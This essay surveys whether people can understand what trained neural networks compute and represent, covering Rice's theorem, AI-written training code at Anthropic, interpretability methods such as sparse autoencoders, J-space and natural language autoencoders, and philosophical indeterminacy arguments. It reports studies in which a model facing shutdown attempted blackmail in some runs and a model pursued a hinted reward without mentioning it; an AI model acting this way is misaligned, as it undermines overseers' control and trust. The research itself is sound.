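
In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program computes, such as "adds correctly modulo 113". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it. This does not mean that inspecting a particular program must fail.

Suppose we had a checker that could always determine whether a program adds correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then adds its two inputs. The new program adds correctly exactly when P finishes. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any given program finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so no such checker can exist.

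The theorem does not directly apply to one finite network. It rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but leaves open whether people can answer the question for a particular program. The proof also depends on programs that may run forever, whereas a network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If there are finitely many inputs, a computer can try them all, which takes well under a second for the network that adds modulo 113. A model that can write unlimited notes and read them back is closer to an arbitrary program, and the theorem does apply to the whole class of such systems. Even then, the theorem covers only what a program computes, not what its internal states mean.

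But testing every input quickly becomes impractical. A computer checking a million sums a second would take about twelve days to check all sums of two numbers with up to six digits, and about three million years for numbers with up to ten. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments could receive more than 10⁹³ different messages of twenty fragments each, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

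Verification programs can prove something about a whole range of inputs at once, but no known method is fast on every network. For a very common type of network, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, deciding whether any input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A fast general method would therefore also solve many scheduling and routing problems that have no known fast solution. This result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to check, especially once people know how it works. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some properties of a network can be infeasible to find even for someone who has all its weights.

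### Whether some systems must be incomprehensible

In his 2019 paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the stronger claim that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. His reasoning is that a complete explanation would be as complicated as the system itself, so any explanation simple enough to follow has to leave things out.

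By this standard, nobody understands the network that adds modulo 113 either, because the published account misses 5 percent of the variation in its scores. Most people would still say that Nanda and colleagues found out how it adds. Complete accuracy is a strange requirement, and we do not apply it to explanations of hearts or bridges. Yampolskiy has a good answer, though, which is that an explanation may leave out exactly what matters. With the small network, researchers can run all 12,769 sums to check that the missing 5 percent does no harm. Nobody can test every possible input to a large model, and the part missing from the explanation might be what makes the model do something terrible on one request in a billion.

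A counting argument proves that some systems have no short description. There are more strings of a given number of bits than shorter strings, so some strings cannot be compressed. If someone filled in the answers to the 12,769 questions at random, a network could do no better than memorise them. Any full account of its behaviour would probably be about as long as the list, but there would also be nothing in the network to understand. The network that learned to add was trained on 30 percent of the questions and then answered nearly all the others correctly, so it must have learned some regularity. Success on new cases is evidence that a shorter account of a system's behaviour exists.

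The shorter account could still be enormous. A model that can discuss chemistry, contract law and cooking may rely on millions of regularities, each with its own exceptions, and nobody could read them all in a lifetime. This seems the most plausible version of Yampolskiy's claim, and it depends on how much the system has learned. Superior ability alone doesn't put a system beyond our understanding, because a programmer can know exactly how a simple chess program looks ahead and still lose to it every time. A group might also understand an account that is too long for one person. No biologist knows everything that biologists collectively know about the cell, and researchers could divide up a network in a similar way, perhaps with machines to help. Yampolskiy gives good reasons to expect our understanding of such systems to stay partial, but he doesn't prove that any learned system is beyond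 what people could understand together.

### When an AI writes the training code

Step 1 has looked safe so far because the researchers wrote their own training code. That description is no longer accurate at the large AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

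These figures depend on what the company counts. The 80 percent figure covers lines that reached production. Anthropic considers it conservative because its method of attributing lines to Claude has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Its leaders have also claimed 90 percent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted an earlier claim of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a spokesperson put the company-wide figure between 70 and 90 percent, while the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said that AI wrote all of his code.

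The newest figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, where the company stated that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The prospectus does not define a contribution, and no outside party has verified the number. In an independent review described in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of this to AI. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could publish.

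The premise, however, is that designers know the algorithm, and people can know code they did not write. Programmers at any large company depend on the work of colleagues they have never met. Claude writes ordinary code, which a programmer can read line by line, unlike a table of weights. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now roughly as good as code written by people, including in how easily another engineer can understand and build on it. The part that matters most may be short. A designer could carefully study a 200-line training program like Karpathy's, no matter who wrote it. The published percentages do not show how much of this central code Claude wrote.

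The volume of code is a more serious problem. From July through September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. One employee, who was not stating the company's position, described losing track of the work they direct, writing that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

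People have never fully understood the code they write. When Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chat site. The engineers had missed those bugs, even though the failures followed from lines they had written.

AI is also taking over some of the inputs described in step 2. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* listed generating and processing training data among Claude's jobs, along with running experiments and automating safety audits. People still direct most of this work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision.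 None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted two weaknesses of such measurements, the lack of a standard method and the use of AI to judge AI's work. Human supervision is also limited. About 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on the company's main internal platform. The company's monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

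Anthropic evidently thinks it could lose human understanding. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quoted an amended version of the company's prospectus. In it, Anthropic said it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new generations of models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if this becomes technically possible.

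Suppose that it happened anyway, and an AI wrote a training procedure that no person had read. The designers' argument would then apply to the AI, but the argument would be no stronger at step 3. The people who wrote the code that produced the adding network could not learn about the five circles from knowing every line of it. An AI that wrote the same code would also have to examine the weights to find them. It might do so much faster than a person could, but that would be because it was better at inspecting weights.

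## How much of a trained network's meaning can be read from the inside

Anyone who has a trained network's weights, whether a person or another AI, can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the network from the same starting point as often as they like. They can also remove a component, see what goes wrong, and put it back. Neuroscientists have no such access to a brain, because electrodes reach only a tiny share of its neurons and nobody can return it to exactly the state it was in a minute ago. If those inspecting a network still cannot say what its states mean, perhaps their tools are too new.

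Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He acknowledged the designers' ignorance, comparing training to growing a plant on a trellis, where the gardener sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact shape. But after decades in which most people thought networks were inscrutable, researchers had learned within about a year to trace some of a model's reasoning and identify millions of concepts inside it. Amodei said he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, a scan that could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He feared that very powerful models would arrive sooner.

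Amodei says openly that the company he runs hopes to profit from interpretability. His forecast is also more modest than it sounds, because a scan could detect dangerous tendencies in a model and still leave most of its states uninterpreted, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a brain scan without learning what the patient believes.

### Breaking activations into features

In image networks, researchers found single units that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and they could see that a car unit used wheels underneath as evidence of a car. But most units in a language model respond to a mixture of unrelated words and topics. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more concepts to represent than it has units, so it represents each concept by a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap.

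A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these patterns. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The standard version has two equations:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the original network. The first equation turns it into a much longer list, f, which gives the strength of each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be switched off. The second equation tries to rebuild the activations from the features, and x̂ is the result. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make this quantity small:

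‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstructed activations. The second part penalizes every active feature, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each x from only a few. Researchers choose λ, which sets how much accuracy they will give up for fewer active features.

In a toy case with two activations, three features have the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. Both matrices use these patterns, and the offsets are zero. If the activations are (2, 0), the first equation gives 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0. The second equation then rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. Three concepts fit into two numbers because only one is present at a time. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73), but the autoencoder gives each of those concepts a strength of only 1. Real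 layers have thousands of activations, so the patterns interfere much less, but the method still depends on few concepts being active at once.

The equations don't specify what each feature means. A person, or more often another AI, names the feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most. McDermott's warning about programmers who call a part of a program UNDERSTAND also applies to these labels. One way to check a label is to change the feature's strength. When Anthropic's researchers greatly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model produced text about the bridge in unrelated conversations.

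Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One of them represented genres of music that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 percent.

### Tracing an answer through features

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. For that, Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs, and in 2025 they used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built each graph in four steps:

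1. They trained a substitute for the parts of the network that process each word separately. Its features read the activations at one layer and add to the results of later layers.
2. They ran the model on one prompt and held fixed which earlier words each attention head drew on. They also kept a record of whatever the substitute got wrong. With these things fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, words and errors.
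3. They drew an arrow for each contribution. If an earlier feature has strength 3 and each unit of it adds 0.5 to a later feature's input, the arrow has a weight of 1.5.
4. They removed weak arrows and grouped similar features until a person could read the graph.

When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Anthropic also found features that Haiku uses in several languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the model activates a shared concept of largeness and then translates it into the language of the question.

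In the best-known example, the researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, although they had set out to show that it picks a rhyming word at the end of the line without planning ahead. To test whether these features affected the output, they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, and Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a different line that led up to "green", although that does not rhyme.

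This state stands for a word the model has not yet written, and the model uses it to stand for that word, so it is a representation in the full sense. No designer put it there, and the people who studied it had expected not to find it.

Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, a graph shows only part of the computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) adds that the graphs do not fully explain why attention heads draw on the words they do, and that the connections between features are too noisy to read except on one prompt at a time. Each graph therefore explains a single answer, whereas the account of the network that adds numbers using five circles covers everything that network does.

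### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Some sceptics doubt that the features belong to the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They scored the features with the usual automatic method, in which an AI describes a feature from sample texts and the score depends on how well the description predicts where else the feature is active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

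The structure of the text can explain this result. A random network turns the word "Monday" into similar numbers whenever it occurs, and an autoencoder can pick out that pattern as a feature that gets labeled "Monday". A good score therefore does not show that a network learned a concept, let alone that it uses one. The scores do not measure how abstract a feature is, and Heap and colleagues recommend measuring that separately. The rhyme result does not depend on such scores, because suppressing the feature changed the line that Haiku wrote.

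Google DeepMind's interpretability team was disappointed with sparse autoencoders for a more practical reason. In March 2025, the team published a test of methods for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe, which can use all the activations, was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training examples. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features did worse on those new kinds. The team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders. By the end of the year, the team, led by Neel Nanda, whose earlier study had reverse-engineered modular addition, was arguing for a pragmatic approach in which researchers choose problems where they can measure success and use the simplest method that works.

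The DeepMind result counts against sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't show that meanings are unreadable, because a simple probe found information about harmful intent in the activations. To use a probe, however, researchers have to know what they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which are the ones designers are most likely to miss.

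In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work on one technique after another had, predictably, produced little of practical use. A large model fills about a terabyte, and they doubted that anyone could compress its workings into an account short enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to start with large-scale patterns, as meteorologists and psychologists do, rather than with the equivalent of single molecules or neurons. Researchers would find the overall pattern of activity that goes with something like honesty and learn to adjust it, without tracing every connection underneath.

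A critic could reasonably say that nothing forces a trained network to be as orderly as I-beams and bridges, which people designed to be explicable. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to the hope of a complete explanation built up from the smallest parts, but the top-down approach they prefer also reads meanings from a network's activations. They can therefore accept that designers will learn what many of a model's states mean.

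### Networks trained to be readable

Unlike other people with a copy of the weights, designers can train the network differently. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections for a researcher to follow.

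The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it when every other part was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When they froze the circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance collapsed.

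The complete circuit for closing quotations has nine connections. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. From reading the circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on very long nested lists, which nobody had tried, because the extra text lowers the average. When they tested one, the model left out the second bracket, and so did an ordinary model of similar ability.

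Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the activations representing the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and used a bridge to carry the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

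*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later study of the same kind of model, reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. So a network's opacity depends partly on how its designers trained it. But Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones, and they leave open the possibility that highly capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

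### Words a model is ready to say

The next advance worked on full-sized commercial models. In July 2026, Anthropic published a study by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures which words a model would become more likely to say, now or later in the text, if someone changed an activation slightly. On a single prompt, the result mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever it happens to be doing at that moment. The researchers therefore averaged over a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

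J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of activations at that layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same word or any later one. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own final step, which turns the last layer into a score for each word. This gives a ranked list of words. "J-space" is their name for everything they can build by combining a few of these word patterns, usually no more than 25.

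For example, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to complete. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the model seems to have identified the animal before it computed the number. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked only because the "spider" pattern already contained some "8".

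The lens also showed planned rhymes. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model was going to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" at every position in the text, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations, but it has a disproportionately large influence on reasoning. In a test on 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues divided the model's representation of the unspoken step into the part inside J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the outside part. The latter fell to 6 percent when the researchers prevented the swap from indirectly changing J-space.

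Much of the rest seems to serve more routine work. After the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. It then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so whatever keeps it writing in Spanish must be stored in a form that the swap did not change.

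Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Some of the word lists still make no sense to the researchers. The lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and nobody knows whether this is because of the model or the lens. Researchers also don't know how a concept gets into J-space. The method can name only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. If a model tracks something people have no word for, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think possible, the lens will at best show loosely related words.

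### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to describe a model's activations in whole sentences. They make two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in English. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The method has the same basic aim as a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a paragraph of English instead of a list of features.

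The score is the share of variation in the activations that is recovered when they are rebuilt from their English descriptions. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. On three Claude models, the pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The pairs could in principle have developed a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and found that the scores fell only slightly.

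The researchers also tried the carrot rhyme on Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, rebuilt the activation from each version of the text, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house", though some lines were odd.

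Descriptions from the rhyme experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders* also mentioned an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. Such inventions are common, though broad themes are right more often than details. A statement is also more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring words. False statements about what the model was thinking are much harder to catch than false statements about the prompt, which anyone can check.

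*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the score compares two lists of numbers and does not measure whether the description is true. A false sentence can score well if it leads the second copy to the right numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements lowered the score more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be reliable in individual cases. They also found that false statements stayed about equally common during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that in three families of open models, unsupported details instead increased as the descriptions became more useful. It proposes a different training signal that limits the increase.

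Other tests suggest that the descriptions contain real information. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of how each model's activations differed from the original model's revealed the word in most cases. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B was asked to judge traits such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better when it saw descriptions of its activations than when it saw the text itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions do more than summarise the text, though the copy that writes them has had extra training and may add some inferences of its own.

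None of these percentages measures the share of a model's meaning that people can now read. J-space covers less than a tenth of the variation but accounts for most of the effect in two-step reasoning. Descriptions that preserve well over half of the variation still contain many false claims.

### From concepts to beliefs

Even a complete list of a network's concepts would not show what the network treats as true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argued that we understand people mainly through their attitudes to propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. A person may believe, doubt, hope or merely imagine that it is raining, for example. He proposed "thought logging" as a goal for researchers, meaning a record of all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. The methods he examined, including sparse autoencoders, mostly find concepts.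 A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge shows that the bridge has come up in some way, but not what the model treats as true about it.

A list of the concepts found in a network doesn't show how they fit together. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts but mean different things. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them.

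The lens also leaves the model's attitude toward a concept unclear. In a safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". These words could reflect a plan, but they could equally reflect the model's understanding of what kind of story this was. In 180 ordinary runs, it never attempted blackmail.

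The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed these and related patterns, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, but the result suggests that "fake" functioned partly as a belief that the situation was not real. To distinguish a belief from a passing association, researchers have to find out what the state does, which they cannot learn from a list of words.

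Descriptions of activations in full sentences come closer to what Chalmers wants. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but hinted in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and added the resulting difference to the activations, the model became much more likely to give an odd number. Reversing a proposition changed the behaviour, which is stronger evidence of something like a belief than the appearance of a word. However, this is one artificial case, and small changes to the prompt alter the behaviour.

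A description written as a sentence can still misstate the model's attitude. The same researchers used descriptions to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. The model was evidently working on the topic of testing, not suspecting that it was being tested. The estimates do rise and fall when the researchers make a situation more or less like a test, but they can only check the method this way because nobody can look up the model's true belief.

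Even an imperfect reading of a model's activations can help researchers find a fault in its training data. Early versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had inferred, from slight and misleading cues, that the user's first language was Russian, a working assumption that nobody had written anywhere. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated a foreign-language question into English but left the answer in the original language. Anthropic had those examples before training began, but its researchers looked for them only after reading the model's activations.

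## Whether there is one correct reading of a network or of an axiom

Better tools for reading a network's activations can help only if the activations have a definite meaning. Several logicians and philosophers have argued that nothing inside a system fixes a single meaning, whether the system is a list of axioms or a person speaking a language. If that is also true of networks, an inspector with perfect tools and unlimited time could still find several equally good readings.

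### Numbers that nobody intended

Mathematicians mean the Peano axioms to describe the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. But the usual version is first-order, which means that its axioms make claims about numbers and not about sets of numbers, and in 1934 the logician Thoralf Skolem constructed structures with extra "numbers" in which all these axioms are still true. We can show that such structures exist in four steps:

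1. Add a new name, c, and an endless list of new axioms: c is greater than 0, c is greater than 1, c is greater than 2, and so on.
2. Any proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of these axioms. If the largest number in them is a million, they are all true of the ordinary numbers when c stands for a million and one.
3. So no proof from the longer list can reach a contradiction.
4. Gödel proved, in a different theorem from the ones discussed earlier, that any first-order axioms that do not lead to a contradiction are true of some structure.

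In that structure, c is larger than every ordinary number. The structure also contains c + 1, c − 1 and 2c, and counting down from c never reaches zero.

First-order induction does not rule out these unintended numbers. It covers only properties that a formula of arithmetic can express, and in these structures no formula picks out exactly the ordinary numbers. If one did, induction would show that every number is ordinary, because zero is ordinary and so is the number after any ordinary number. More axioms would not help. Even if we took every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, which would remove the incompleteness that Gödel found, the same four steps would produce unintended numbers.

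Second-order axioms do exclude the extra numbers, because their principle of induction covers all properties. But this works only if "all properties" has its intended meaning, and a sceptic can ask what gives it that meaning. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that if the elements of an unintended structure can be listed, no computer program can do its addition. Requiring addition to be computable therefore also excludes these structures. The sceptic will answer that a program computes something only if it stops after finitely many steps, and that "finitely many" is exactly the idea the first-order axioms failed to capture. Most of us are confident that we know what "finite" means, but we can't have learned it from first-order axioms alone.

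### Reassigned words

Putnam used results of this kind to argue that even a complete and true theory does not determine what its words refer to. Suppose the world contains only a barking dog, Rex, and a sleeping cat, Tib, and that Rex is watching Tib. Now let "Rex" refer to the cat and "Tib" to the dog. Let "barking" apply to whatever is asleep, let "asleep" apply to whatever is barking, and let "x is watching y" mean that y is watching x. "Rex is barking" is still true, because it now means that the cat is asleep. "Rex is watching Tib" is also true, and every other sentence in these words keeps its truth value. We can do the same with any number of objects.

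The natural reply is that "Rex" refers to the dog because the dog causes people to use the name. Putnam answered that this adds one more sentence to the theory, and that we can reassign what "cause" refers to as well. His critics said that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, whether or not anyone has a theory about it. The philosopher David Lewis added that some properties are better candidates for meanings than others. In a world with thousands of animals, most reassignments would make "asleep" stand for an arbitrary collection of them. On Lewis's view, the word means the more natural property unless something else about its use outweighs this.

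W. V. Quine had reached a similar conclusion in 1960 by imagining a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any known one. They say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one would not settle the matter, because the linguist must first have translated "the same as", and someone who translates that phrase differently can keep the other reading. Quine believed that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still contradict each other. He thought there would be no further fact that made one of them correct.

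### Faults and functions

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a woman means addition when she says "plus". If she has never added a number as large as 57, her past answers fit both addition and a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

Kripke argued that it doesn't help to say she contains a mechanism that adds, as a calculator does, because the same question arises for the calculator. It can handle only finitely many numbers, and sometimes its gears slip or its wires melt. We call the resulting answer a malfunction because the designer meant the machine to add. If another designer had wanted exactly what happens when the gears slip, the same machine would be working perfectly. So which function a machine computes and what counts as a malfunction depend on what its designer intended.

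This supports Samuel's view that a machine's purposes belong to its programmer. That view fits the output of the adding networks, because the researchers who saw "minus zero" knew that they had wanted subtraction. But they had no intentions about the state for undecided columns, which they discovered afterwards. And developers train language models both to predict what people write and to tell the truth, so a model that repeats a popular misconception is working well by the first aim and malfunctioning by the second.

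Without a designer's specification, something else must determine what the network's function is and which of its outputs are errors. The best candidate is its training history, as on Dretske's account. But the network was trained on finitely many questions, just as the woman had done finitely many sums. If no training question involved a number above 999,999, success in training fits both addition and countless rules that differ from it only on larger numbers. To choose among these rules, we have to look at how the network works inside, which helps only if its workings have a single best description.

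### Thousands of explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and accept either.

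The researchers listed the parts of the network that could do the job alone, and found 85 such circuits. They then tried to label each unit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. Each circuit allowed about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. A match was perfect if the network responded exactly as the algorithm would when they swapped activations between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

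A unit can have two labels. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when neither input is true, 0.5 when one is and 0.9 when both are. If we treat anything above 0.3 as "on", the unit computes "or", but with a cutoff of 0.7 it computes "and".

Some of this variety is harmless. The unit in the example counts true inputs, and that description covers both labels. The network may also hardly rely on a circuit that could do the job alone, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to justify whatever their explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would resolve the remaining cases, because a completely different one may need only one more unit.

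Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the hidden layers from two units each to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. But training a network to compute several logical functions at once lowered the number, at least up to four functions. A language model does vastly more than four things, so its states may be much more constrained. Nobody can check this by listing every explanation, because there would be far too many.

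### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The standard test of whether a network follows an algorithm uses a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate values. Take the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". An algorithm could determine whether the first or second name is repeated, then output the other name. To test whether the network follows this algorithm, researchers use the map to find the part of the activations that represents which name is repeated. They replace it with the corresponding part from a text in which the first name is repeated, and check whether the network now answers "Kristi".

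Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be as complicated as we like. Any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for the task, provided that a few technical assumptions hold. The most important is that no layer loses information about the input. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the whole sentence from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and choose activations that make the network give the required answer. (Putnam had argued in 1988 that, on a loose enough definition, any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every program of a simple kind.)

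The researchers also found such maps in practice. Using a separate neural network as the map, they matched the algorithm for the two names perfectly to language models with random weights. They matched it less closely to small models that had finished training without learning the task. None of these models could do the task, so the matches must come from the map.

Linear maps, in which each translated value is a weighted sum of activations, gave a more believable result. As a model with 410 million weights learned the task, the linear match improved, coming close to perfect only at the end of training. The flexible maps also failed on names that Sutter and colleagues had not used to fit them, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the answers. These are good reasons to prefer simple maps that work on new cases. But the researchers admit that they cannot state formally why linear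 maps should be right, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may perform part of the task.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The choice of map affects what researchers find in a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the sequence of squares played, each represented by an arbitrary symbol, and was given no description of the board.

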